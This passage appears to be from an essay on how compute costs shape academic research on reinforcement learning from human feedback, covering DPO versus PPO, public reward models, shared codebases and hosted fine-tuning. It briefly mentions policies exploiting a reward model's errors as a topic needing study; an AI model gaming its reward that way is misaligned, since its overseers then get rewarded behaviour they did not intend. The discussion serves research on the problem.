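The cost of reinforcement learning plausibly leaves its failures less well studied outside large companies. Testing a finished reward model takes little compute. An 8B reward model could score 60,000 preference pairs in about half an H100-hour at peak speed. But to find out how a policy exploits the reward model's errors, researchers have to train a policy against that model, or at least generate many responses and pick the highest-scoring ones. They also need several reward models and seeds to tell a general failure from an accident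 of one run.

No survey cited here counts the studies that researchers gave up for lack of compute. Khandelwal and colleagues found that most respondents would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware, but they asked about AI research in general. Hao and colleagues found that papers that used more computing power tended to get more citations, though the number of GPUs was only modestly correlated with citations. Well-funded groups also have better-known authors and more staff, so this correlation doesn't show that GPUs made the papers better.

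Some evidence suggests that cost affects which method academics study. Chen and colleagues examined whether preference tuning teaches a model to give preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones. They tested released models trained with both RLHF and DPO, but trained their own models only with DPO. They say they focused on DPO partly because it is popular, which they attribute to its lower cost. If many groups do the same, researchers will understand DPO's training dynamics better than PPO's, even if large developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

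Yet the study also shows what a modest amount of compute can achieve. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO for its nine final models took about 590 A100-hours in total, excluding hyperparameter search. The released models it tested ranked the two responses correctly less than 60% of the time on common datasets, and the team's own runs showed that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the starting model ranks wrongly. Most of the authors were at New York University and Princeton, with some at Google DeepMind.

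### What has lowered the barrier?

Groups can now skip several of the expensive steps by using public models. Hwang and Kim trained against a public 2B reward model, so they did not have to collect labels or train a reward model themselves. Rufus-Air's developers also used someone else's reward model. In 16-bit precision, a 2B reward model takes 4 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB for the 8B one in the table.

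The drawback of downloading reward models is that many groups may study the same few. An error in a popular one could then appear in many papers and look like a general property of RLHF. Groups that only download reward models also can't test how the choice of labelers or training data affects the result. Training a small output network on a frozen model, as *OR Else* does, is one way to make several reward models for such tests with little compute, although the approach's low accuracy limits its usefulness.

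Shared code saves staff time, which can be scarcer than GPUs in a small group. Hwang and Kim built their method on Open-R1, a public codebase from Hugging Face. Yang and colleagues used the vLLM engine for generation. Both teams released their code. A PhD student can start from a working training loop instead of connecting a policy, a reward model and a generation engine from scratch.

With hosted training, a group needs no GPUs of its own. The researchers who tuned GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's DPO service could not have trained it on their own hardware, because its weights are not public. Hosted training is useful for studying how preference data changes a commercial model's behaviour, but much less useful for studying how training works, since the customer can't inspect the weights or change the loss. Researchers also can't use a service that trains on fixed pairs to study how a policy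 learns to exploit a reward model, because the policy generates nothing during training.
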